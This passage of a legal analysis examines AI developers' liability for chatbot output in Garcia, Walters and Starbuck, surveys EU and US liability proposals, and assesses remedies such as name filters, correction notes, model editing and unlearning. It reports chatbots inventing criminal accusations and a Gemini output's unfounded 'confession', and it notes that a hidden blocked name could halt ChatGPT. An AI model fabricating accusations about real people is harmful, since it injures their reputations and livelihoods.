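### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

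In the leading American case on chatbots as products, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. He killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Garcia argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that this approach appeals to plaintiffs because it may avoid both the First Amendment and Section 230, and because it gives them standards of care that claims about speech don't offer.

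In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She held that Garcia could bring product claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not about the ideas or expression in the conversations. She also let Garcia sue Google as the alleged maker of a component, which matters to developers whose models reach the public through another company. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Tran quotes her.

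Conway ruled only that Garcia's claims could go forward, and she had to assume that the allegations were true. Tran overstates the ruling in writing that the court resolved the case cleanly as a design defect. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's view of speech.

Garcia's product claims did not depend on anyone at the company knowing about her son's conversations, and to that extent they support a duty that starts before notice. They help Marsh less, because her entire complaint is about what the chatbot said, whereas a court can consider a missing age check without judging any of the chatbot's statements. Under the distinction Conway drew, product law does not cover Marsh's claim.

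### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product and treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or knew of the defect.

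Knowledge matters only to one defense. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. A developer could hardly use this defense when a language model makes things up, because that tendency has been common knowledge for years, but the defense might succeed for a newly discovered kind of failure. Member states may remove the defense within certain limits.

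Under the old directive, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left its hands. Under the new one, it remains liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, as long as the product is within its control. This rule suits a chatbot that its developer changes every few weeks better than an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

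The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A family like Setzer's could therefore bring a claim, but Marsh could not, because the directive doesn't cover a damaged reputation or a lost salary.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 as a companion to the product rules, might have helped her. It would have left national law to decide what counted as fault and which losses deserved compensation, but it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. A breach of a duty of care would have been enough, even without actual knowledge. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual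 Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, wanted strict liability for general-purpose systems instead. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claimants like Marsh still depend on their country's ordinary fault rules and the evidence they can get.

### Bills in the United States

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closer to Marsh's case because its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". It would make developers liable on any of four grounds, and the role of knowledge differs in each.

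For careless design, the claimant must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks. For inadequate warnings, she must prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it given the science of the time. A developer that breaks an express promise about its product is liable regardless of what it knew. The last ground covers products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when people use or misuse them in a foreseeable way, and the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". None of these grounds requires the developer to have known of a particular output.

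The bill's definition of design might still make liability depend on what the developer knew. It defines a product's design as its "intended or known" characteristics, but also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer could argue that behavior nobody had noticed was not known and so was not part of the design. That reading is probably wrong, since the definition also covers the selection of training data and the testing of the model, and a company could otherwise benefit from testing too little. The bill also requires a design to be judged as it was at the time of sale or distribution, which is awkward for a service that keeps changing. The EU's focus on continuing control handles this better.

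If a hospital licensed the chatbot that defamed Marsh, a court would generally dismiss the hospital from the case under the bill, provided the developer was before the court and could pay. The hospital would remain liable if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Feng would do nearly the reverse, putting the duty on the business that offers the chatbot and sparing a developer that only supplies it. They place the duty differently because Feng's rule requires blocking reported sentences, which a hospital can do as easily as anyone, while the bill can require retraining the model, which a hospital cannot do.

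Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, which raises questions of fairness. Those questions are not yet pressing, since PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the bill still in committee in mid-2026. Other proposals take a similar approach. According to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would create claims for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties.

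The newest federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, addresses a different danger and would set safety requirements for the most advanced models. Three House members published an outline of it on November 19, 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties but not compensation for victims. The discussion draft that followed would go further and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

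The word "unintended" rules out a requirement of intent like the one in *Cox*. It doesn't settle whether a victim would have to prove carelessness, so the clause as Hashim and colleagues describe it could mean negligence or strict liability. Jacobs's own example is models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Hacking a company is plainly an action against a third party, but it is doubtful whether telling a clinic something false about Marsh is one. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) describes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, also concerns harm by AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

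The White House has taken the other side on unlawful use by third parties. Its March 2026 framework, Tran reports, recommends that states not hold developers liable for it. That recommendation would not affect Marsh's claim, because the clinic did nothing unlawful by asking about a job applicant. It would affect a claim by someone whose enemy tricked a chatbot into writing a libel that a better safeguard would have prevented.

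### Error rates

A court can easily tell whether a barge had an attendant on board, but has no obvious way to decide how often a chatbot may be wrong. Requiring perfection would not work. Kretschmer and colleagues criticized a draft of the EU's AI Act for requiring training data that were "free of errors and complete", because they considered this incompatible with the statistics behind machine learning. They also doubted that human reviewers could catch the remaining errors, because there are too many outputs to check and rare failures are hard to find even in a representative sample. A developer can always lower its error rate by making the model refuse more questions, but this has its own drawbacks.

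Proponents can reply that negligence and design-defect law do not require a court to choose an acceptable rate. Marsh has to identify a precaution, and the court decides whether it was worth taking. The Future of Life Institute's product bill would direct courts to consider mechanisms for human control, safety and security protocols, and testing before deployment. These factors are broad, and experts will disagree about them, but experts also disagree about the design of cars and drugs.

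Proving causation is harder. If the missing recheck would have caught 80 percent of false accusations, Marsh can argue that it would probably have caught hers. If it would have caught only 30 percent but was cheap enough to be worth adding, the developer was still negligent. Yet each of the 1,000 doctors would struggle to show that the recheck would more likely than not have helped her, and the developer might pay nobody. Software partly solves this problem, because an expert can run the clinic's question through the same model with the recheck added. The EU directive also lets courts presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause.

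### Reputation and speech

Product law developed around injuries to people and property, and courts have resisted extending it to bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The CJEU reached a similar result in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The preamble to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive confirms that information is not a product. If product law excludes bad advice that physically injures a reader, it is unlikely to cover a false statement about a third person.

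But a duty of care can come from negligence law instead of product law. Private people in the United States can already bring defamation claims based on negligence, and Volokh borrows from product law only its method of comparing designs. The mushroom book is also a poor comparison for a model. The Ninth Circuit was unwilling to make the book's publisher check every entry, whereas one change to a model can prevent errors in future answers.

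Speech protections set firmer limits. If Volokh is right that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers, a public official cannot recover for careless design, because *Sullivan* requires actual malice. Calling the claim product liability would probably not help. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), a televangelist sued a magazine for emotional distress over a crude parody, and the Supreme Court still required actual malice. Private people can recover more easily, but *Gertz* does not allow states to impose defamation liability without fault, at least for statements on matters of public concern. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability ground would therefore be vulnerable to constitutional challenge wherever the only injury is to reputation, even though the bill's findings describe a framework "without implicating expressive speech". The Act's ground for careless design is safer, as is an ordinary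 negligence claim by Marsh, who can prove actual harm if the clinic confirms why it turned her down.

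## What a developer can be said to know about its model's output

Marsh's negligence claim does not require proof that anyone at the company had heard of her, but most of the competing rules require some proof of what the company knew or intended. A notice rule applies once the company knows of a falsehood, and an immunity with an exception for intent depends on what its staff wanted or expected. Even if an American court treats a chatbot's answer as the company's own speech, a public figure must prove actual malice. A court applying any of these rules must decide what a company can know about sentences that none of its employees wrote or read.

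### From general to specific knowledge

Every developer knows that language models sometimes make things up. This is a clear case of general knowledge, because it is true of every model and doesn't identify any particular answer as false. It gives the developer a reason to take precautions, but no specific output to block.

A measured error rate is more informative, but under *Viacom* it is still general knowledge, since the developer in the earlier example couldn't name the doctors its model defamed. Actual malice depends instead on whether a publisher thought a statement was probably false, not on whether it could find the statement. Suppose that besides its 1,000 false accusations against a million doctors, the model makes 500 true ones. Two-thirds of its accusations are then false, even though it falsely accuses only one doctor in a thousand. A developer that has measured this knows that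 any accusation its model makes against a doctor is probably false, even if it has never seen that accusation. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a publisher may be reckless if it has obvious reasons to doubt its informant. Under that standard, a newspaper would find it hard to defend printing every tip from a source who was wrong two times in three.

An evaluation can give a developer specific knowledge before any user sees the model. If a tester asks about 500 named doctors, reads the answers and finds the false one about Marsh, the company knows of that falsehood as surely as if she had complained. An evaluation may instead show that the model often confuses people who share a name. The company then knows what is going wrong and can work on it, but it can't list the victims. *Viacom*'s categories don't fit this case well, because the infringing clips on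 a video site come from many separate uploaders, not from one defect the site could repair.

Marsh's complaint is the clearest source of specific knowledge, but it shows only that the model produced a sentence once. The developer still has to determine whether the model will repeat it, and can learn much about that by prompting the model about Marsh a few dozen times.

Finally, software may flag an answer as a likely false accusation and store the flag in a log that nobody opens. The flag is specific, but Feng would not count it as knowledge because no person has read it. The CJEU and Judge Seeborg were more willing to attribute to a company knowledge of what its review software had examined. American libel law is closer to Feng's view. In *Sullivan*, the New York Times had printed an advertisement that stories in its own files contradicted, and the Supreme Court held that the files did not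 prove that the Times knew of the errors. An unread flag is much like an unread file. But if the company arranged for nobody to read the flag, a court could find purposeful avoidance, which counted as actual malice in *Harte-Hanks*.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement, argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a program that it knew would make things up. He could rely only on this most general kind of knowledge, because he had not complained to the company before suing and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the accusation.

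The facts were also unusually bad for Walters. Frederick Riehl, the journalist who received the false summary, sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, which had filed the lawsuit he was asking about. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts that he first pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link, which it said it could not open. When he tried again, it invented a lawsuit against Walters. Riehl had the real complaint and knew that Walters had never had access to the foundation's finances. He and Walters later tried to reproduce the error, but there was no evidence that ChatGPT made it again.

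In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that ChatGPT's output could be wrong, he had seen it produce fiction before, and the training data for the version he was using did not cover events as recent as the lawsuit. She held that the accusation was not defamatory because Riehl did not believe it.

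This part of the ruling would not necessarily defeat Marsh, because the clinic that asked about her had no court filing to compare with the answer and no inside knowledge of her career. Much depends on whether the warnings would have been enough without Riehl's other reasons for doubt. If they would, Goldman observes, there is no point in bringing such lawsuits. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had made the same prediction when OpenAI filed its brief.

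OpenAI also used its disclaimers to answer the charge of recklessness, arguing that a company that warns its users of errors is being careful. That argument is reasonable while the company knows only in general that its model makes errors, because users who read the warning then know roughly what the company knows. It is a poor argument once the company has Marsh's proof, because the company then knows that this particular answer is wrong, and the clinic cannot learn that from a notice that answers may contain mistakes.

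On negligence, Cason found that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. She rejected his argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it knew the program would make mistakes. On that theory, she wrote, a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every error, which would be strict liability. She was right about Walters's argument, but a plaintiff who identified an inexpensive and effective way to recheck the output would be making a different argument.

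Such a plaintiff might still have trouble in Georgia, where professional custom largely determines how careful a publisher must be. Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the biggest company in the field, more or less sets its own standard. If no developer rechecks accusations, a Georgia court might find that none is required to.

Cason also held that Walters was a public figure and had not shown actual malice. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes her finding that nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing that Riehl's output "would probably be false". AEI distinguishes, as *Viacom* did, between knowing that errors are possible and being aware that a specific output is probably wrong.

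However, Cason also relied on unrebutted expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors, and Goldman reads her as implying that efforts like these rule out actual malice altogether. That would go too far, because a company can make fewer mistakes than all its competitors and still knowingly leave a particular mistake uncorrected. The order only weakly supports Goldman's reading, because nobody had told OpenAI about the error concerning Walters, and he had testified that it did him no harm.

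### Whose knowledge is the company's

A company has no mind, so courts look for actual malice in its employees. *Sullivan* required that this state of mind be "brought home" to the people in the organization responsible for the publication. That somebody at the Times could have found the contradicting stories was not enough. A plaintiff who sues a newspaper can usually name the reporter who wrote the article and the editor who approved it, and ask what each believed when it appeared.

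Nobody plays those roles when a chatbot answers a question. OpenAI argued that Walters had to identify particular individuals who acted with actual malice, and that no employee had drafted, reviewed or known about the output. Its expert added that a developer could not feasibly check the accuracy of answers that a model produces almost instantly. In a footnote, OpenAI suggested that Walters was highly unlikely to ever meet the standard, because his complaint was about a computer's output. If courts accepted that, a rule meant to protect journalists who make honest mistakes would make AI developers nearly immune to such claims by public figures, whatever those figures had told the company.

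The rule can apply without that result if courts look for the employee who decides whether the model may keep producing an output. Nobody chose the model's first false sentence about Marsh, but after she complains, someone has the authority to block the claim or can pass her letter to a person who does. If the person with that authority reads her proof and leaves the model unchanged, that person has made a decision about a known falsehood, like an editor who reprints a story after learning that it is wrong.

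In a large company, Marsh's letter may reach a lawyer who can't change the model and never reach the engineers who can. If a court requires the same person to have both the knowledge and the responsibility, a company is safer when its lawyers don't pass complaints on to its engineers. *Harte-Hanks* would help Marsh if the company kept its lawyers and engineers apart on purpose, but less if the letter was lost between departments. Losing the letter might still be good evidence of negligence.

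### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, argued that Google had heard from him before the falsehoods appeared, an argument Walters could not make against the company he sued. According to Starbuck's *Complaint*, his lawyers wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receipt. He sued over 22 outputs that Google's software produced between August 14 and October 17. The outputs included accusations of rape, stalking and taking part in the January 6 riot at the U.S. Capitol, and they often cited articles that did not exist.

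In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case. It did not argue that the accusations were true, and it assumed for purposes of the motion that an AI output can be defamatory. On July 24, Judge Adams (2026) let the whole claim proceed.

The decision is little indication of whether Starbuck will win, because at this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations, draws reasonable inferences in his favor and asks only whether recovery is conceivable. As Adams put it, success has to be possible, not probable. Federal courts apply a stricter test, requiring a plausible claim, and Volokh and Bambauer call Delaware's pleading rules unusually permissive. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024, but lost his case sixteen months later. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to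 Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* was a single paragraph that gave no reasons.

Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams replied that Cason had decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams had no such evidence in the Delaware case, so she could not tell what disclaimers Google's users had seen, or whether they were prominent. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so a plaintiff there could win even if the only reader doubted the answer, as Riehl did in *Walters*, provided a reasonable reader could have taken it as fact.

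Neither side had shown Adams the two letters. Google argued that Starbuck should have described their contents, and that notice to its lawyers was not notice to the engineers responsible for the output. Adams held it possible that the letters identified the same 22 claims, that they reached the people responsible for policing the software, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. She knew of no binding authority requiring a plaintiff to write to the right employees. With so little case law on how the "brought home" rule applies to AI, she was not convinced that the legal department fell outside the responsible group, especially since creating and managing such software is "certainly a team effort".

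Both letters came before all 22 outputs, so at most they reported the same accusations in earlier answers. Four of the 22 outputs place Starbuck at the January 6 riot. If a letter had denied that claim and offered proof, Google would have had specific knowledge of it when the software repeated it. The October 17 output accused him of shooting a man in the leg in a Nashville parking lot, and Google could hardly have known this was false from a letter that never mentioned a shooting. The Eleventh Circuit faced a similar question in *Athos* and refused to treat notice of some infringing clips as knowledge of others.

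But the analogy with *Athos* is imperfect. YouTube had to make a separate legal judgment about each clip, because some might have been lawful. If Google's staff knew that their software regularly generated false criminal accusations against Starbuck, along with fake newspaper articles to support them, they had good reason to think that the next accusation would be false too. They could also have acted on that knowledge, for instance by filtering criminal accusations that mention his name. This knowledge is more specific than knowing that models make mistakes, but less specific than knowing about the parking lot. A court could find it enough for recklessness without holding that a company knows every falsehood its models might produce.

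### From Bard to Gemini

Starbuck also relies on his much earlier warnings about Bard, Google's first chatbot of this kind. In December 2023 he found that Bard was linking him to Richard Spencer, a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive and its chief scientist. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who had tested Bard and knew two engineers working on it, asked him to email her the details. Starbuck later posted again, also tagging Jack Krawczyk, a senior director at Bard, who then followed his account. Two days after that post, in February 2024, Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned.

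These events show why it matters whose knowledge counts. Sonnenberg plainly knew of the problem, but nothing in the complaint suggests she could fix it. Krawczyk was closer to the decisions, but following someone on X doesn't prove he had read the post or believed it.

In February 2024, before the 22 outputs, Google had also combined Bard with Gemini under the Gemini name. Google objected that the old posts concerned a different system and different statements. Adams declined to disregard the posts, reasoning that because Google had merged the two products, they might not be as separate as it claimed and "may share a defamatory design".

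The merger is weak evidence of that, since a company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, or change the name and keep the model. Starbuck attributes most of the outputs from August 14 to 21 to a third system, Gemma, and most of the later ones to Gemini. A falsehood can disappear when a developer trains a new model, or survive because the new model learned from some of the same data, so an old complaint can't establish that the new model will repeat the claim.

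After the complaint, Google would still know that Starbuck denied any link to Spencer, and it could have asked each new model about this before release. An output filter works separately from the model, so an entry made for Bard could have stayed in place for Gemini. It seems fair to treat a company as still knowing that a reported claim is false, and to expect it to check whether the next version repeats the claim. But none of the 22 outputs in Starbuck's lawsuit repeats the claim about Spencer, so the posts about Bard help him only as evidence that Google had long known of a tendency to invent things about him.

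### A chatbot's account of its own design

According to Starbuck's complaint, Gemini answered a prompt in September 2025 with text that described its falsehoods about him as not a bug but a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagreed politically. It also gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received false information about him. Starbuck presents both statements as admissions.

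Google argued that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a program that, by his own account, constantly made things up about him, and that manipulative prompts had produced the supposed confession. Adams would not draw that inference against a plaintiff before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence to the other. She thought it possible that the software could review its own programming, had learned that Google designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and had reported this accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not disregard it without any discovery. She also inferred from the figure of 2.8 million users that people other than Starbuck had received the outputs.

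Clay Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) calls this theory of malice "sensational", a word it borrows from the judge. Volokh thinks Starbuck's other allegations could support liability, but in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) he calls the admissions "red herrings" and does not consider them even evidence of what the facts are. He adds that actual malice has to be Google's, not the AI's.

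Volokh is right about what such statements prove, because a language model composes an account of its own origins the same way it composes any other answer. Unless its developer has given it the relevant records, it has no reliable source for what executives intended or how many people received an answer. According to the complaint, for example, when Starbuck asked Bard about its falsehoods in 2023, the chatbot's answer was that Google had acknowledged the error and apologized. Starbuck says Google had done neither. The user count is also suspicious, because the complaint appears to date it to September 9 but gives exactly the same number for the day Starbuck sued, more than six weeks later.

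A chatbot's statements about itself can be informative. Developers often give their models written instructions that users don't see, and a model can sometimes reproduce them accurately. If Gemini had quoted an instruction about Starbuck, his lawyers would have had a good reason to ask Google for the original document. The evidence would then be that document and testimony from whoever wrote it. On its own, the supposed confession mainly shows that Gemini would produce a confession when asked for one.

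### What discovery could establish

The two letters would show which accusations Starbuck reported and what proof he offered, and Google's records should show who opened the letters and where they went next. Internal messages could reveal whether anyone with authority over the software discussed his complaint, tried a fix or decided against one. Courts have made AI companies produce such material in other disputes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages and emails about its training process in copyright suits, after rejecting most of the company's claims that they were confidential legal advice. Google may raise the same objection, particularly since Starbuck wrote to its lawyers.

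Technical records could answer questions that Adams had to leave open, such as whether Bard, Gemma and Gemini shared training data or safeguards, whether Google had a working way to block claims about a named person, and how long a block would normally take. The timing matters because the first five outputs appeared two weeks after the first letter but only two days after the second. Training data and instructions would also be much better evidence of deliberate bias than anything Gemini wrote about itself.

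Starbuck also has to show who read the outputs. The complaint describes a woman whose mothers' group had found a biography accusing him of assault, and a stranger who believed he had been at the Capitol riot, but it doesn't name either of them or date the encounters more precisely than 2025. If people read those answers before Google received the letters, the encounters would be proof of harm, but not of harm that Google knowingly allowed. Logs might identify other readers, but they might also show that many of the 22 outputs went to people who already knew the software was making things up about Starbuck and were testing it. Volokh regards such outputs as a weaker basis for liability.

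Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. A message from a responsible engineer acknowledging the letters and choosing to do nothing would be strong evidence of it. If the records show that the letters never left the legal department, the court will have to decide whether Google's lawyers were among the people responsible for what its software published.

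## Whether a developer can take down what a model might say

Suppose Google's records show that an engineer with the right authority read Starbuck's letters and wanted to comply. On a forum, the engineer would delete the posts, but a generative model has no posts to delete. A duty to act on knowledge can therefore require only other steps that the engineer could take.

### No item to delete

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probabilities come from billions of parameters, none of which contains the sentence about Marsh. The model produces that sentence when the clinic asks its question, and the sentence may never have existed before.

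The accusation that Marsh sells prescriptions can also be worded in countless ways. The chance that a question produces the accusation is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that make it. Her complaint quotes one of these answers, and blocking that exact string would hardly change the sum. The developer has to bring the sum close to zero for every question people might ask about her, or the accusation will return in other words, as it did after the Munich publishers complained.

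In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that copyright notices work differently for generative systems than for hosts. A DMCA notice to a host is a "roadmap" to a file that already exists, which the host can compare with the copyrighted work. A notice to a generative system is "a notice against future generations", which may differ from one another and resemble the work in different ways. They therefore expect copyright owners to submit catalogs of works to block, much as they do with Content ID, rather than report individual outputs. They doubt that section 512 covers most generative services, but they think courts would gradually move toward its rules anyway, because two decades of precedents have shaped what judges expect of a responsible online company.

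Defamation is easier to recognize than copyright infringement in one respect. Most readers would agree on whether an answer includes the claim that Marsh lost her license, whereas no program can reliably apply copyright's test of "substantial similarity." But a copyright owner can supply the work for comparison, while Marsh can only describe a claim.

### Blocking a name

The simplest measure is a filter outside the model that scans each answer and blocks any that contains a listed name. It costs almost nothing, takes effect at once and catches every wording that includes the name.

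In November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT ended any conversation in which the name "David Mayer" appeared. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same result for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza to the list, and traced the practice of blocking names to Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had said that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed misconduct at a company. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley also wrote in 2023 about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had invented about him.

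OpenAI did not confirm this explanation. According to the Deccan Herald, a spokesperson said ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The company called the block on Mayer's name a mistake by one of its tools. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, which criticizes such blocks as a response to legal threats, describes the Ars Technica account as mostly speculation. The Ars Technica reporter replied that the filter certainly dated from the settlement with Hood. That is plausible for Hood's name, but the evidence for the other names is circumstantial.

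Whatever its origin, the block suppressed much true and harmless text along with falsehoods. ChatGPT could no longer tell anyone that Hood was a whistleblower. A teacher with a student named David Mayer could not have used it to sort a class list. The block also let strangers interfere with ChatGPT's use. A website could stop ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a listed name to the text, and Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image with "David Mayer" in barely legible type could end a session.

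The block was also too narrow. Ars Technica found that it did not affect OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. A chatbot built on the API could have kept accusing Hood after ChatGPT had stopped. ChatGPT also did not block the name of Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time.

Volokh's proposed filter would block text in which a listed name appears near a word such as "felony". It would have allowed the class list, but it would still have blocked a sentence saying that Hood had never committed a felony.

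### Filtering by meaning

A better filter compares claims instead of words. It has to find the name, then check whether the answer is about the right Marsh and whether it asserts the reported falsehood. "Marsh lost her license" and "a blog falsely claimed that Marsh lost her license" share most of their words, but the filter should block only the first.

Filters that look for exact text matches are easy to build but miss a lot. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered one that checked its suggestions and the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, against public code. Lee and colleagues point out that a match of 149 characters would get through. In 2024 they wrote that filtering was an unsolved problem even against a known list of works.

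Developers can now have a second language model make the comparison. Researchers already use models for this kind of task. For example, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, used one to judge whether answers had the same meaning as the correct ones. A developer would pay for an extra model call only when an answer names someone on the list. The user would also wait longer, because the software must hold the answer until the check finishes.

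*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that filtering requires the system to keep the information it is supposed to suppress. To block the accusation against Marsh, the developer needs a record that links her to it. She would probably accept that, but someone whose complaint is about privacy might not.

### Changing what the model reads

Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. If the claim about Marsh comes from a blog, the developer can exclude that page, or the whole site, from what the model receives. Of all the measures, this is the closest to an ordinary takedown, because the page is a fixed item with an address. The developer can do it quickly and reverse it easily, though excluding a whole site also removes its accurate content.

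Excluding a page does not work when no page contains the falsehood. It would not have helped the Munich publishers, whose supposed links to dubious firms appeared in none of Google's sources, or Jeffery Battle, in whose case every source was true. It also does not remove a claim that the model learned from the blog during training.

The developer can instead add a correction to the model's input. Ren and colleagues tested a method called SCR, which stores corrections as text and supplies the relevant ones to the model along with each question. They applied a series of corrections to a small reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on output from DeepSeek's R1. The model gave the corrected answer 90 percent of the time with SCR, compared with 46 percent for the best method that altered its parameters. But SCR makes answers slower and more expensive, because the software has to search the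 corrections and the model has to process more text.

The stored note about Marsh could simply state that she holds a valid license. If it mentioned the accusation in order to deny it, the chatbot might mention the accusation to people who had never heard of it.

### Editing the model's associations

Model editing changes the parameters themselves. Researchers write a fact as a triple, such as (Marsh, license status, revoked), and try to replace the last element. In the most common methods, they look for the layers that contribute most to the association, then calculate a small change to those layers' weights that makes the model give the new answer. Making the edit takes longer than storing a note, but afterwards the model answers at its normal speed.

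Ren and colleagues found that edits often fail to carry over when a question is reworded. After a long series of edits with AlphaEdit, one of the more stable methods, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the new answer to 69 percent of the original questions and 55.5 percent of the reworded ones. It correctly answered fewer than 9 percent of the questions that required reasoning from the new fact. A clinic that asked whether Marsh could legally prescribe, rather than whether she had a license, might still get the old answer. In reasoning models, the intermediate reasoning often returned to the outdated fact even when the edit had changed the immediate answer.

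Edits can also damage a model's other knowledge. The reasoning model's score on a test of unrelated questions fell from 15.5 percent to 8 percent after a series of AlphaEdit edits, while SCR left it unchanged. Some older methods did much more damage. A hundred edits with ROME, a method from 2022, reduced accuracy on math problems almost to zero.

The paper traces this damage to the way a model represents information. Activity inside a layer varies strongly in some directions and barely at all in others. For a direction k, the relative distortion is

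R_k = |c_k| / s_k

where c_k is the change that the edit causes in that direction and s_k is the typical size of the signal there. In one late layer of the Llama model, the strongest direction's signal was about 128 million times the weakest's. A change too small to matter in a strong direction can therefore overwhelm a weak one. If successive edits push the same way, the distortion after T edits is about T times that of a single edit. Ren and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that further experiments could refute, but it fits the decline they measured.

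The timing of edits matters for a notice rule because complaints arrive one at a time. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that editing still works when 10,000 changes are made in one batch, but gives much worse results when they are made one after another. Results worsen after fewer edits when several corrections concern the same person. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new method designed for this case had an overall score of 67.3 percent after 20 successive edits to a Llama model and 59.2 percent after 40. Starbuck's lawsuit alone lists 22 outputs. A developer would do better to block each reported claim with a filter immediately and make the permanent corrections later in a batch.

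### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. The idea is more than two decades old, and the EU's right to erasure later gave researchers a practical reason to pursue it. Early work dealt with simple classifiers, from which researchers can sometimes remove one training example's influence exactly. Bogen and colleagues explain that with generative models, researchers mostly settle for making unwanted output less likely. The paper calls this suppression and distinguishes it from removing the data.

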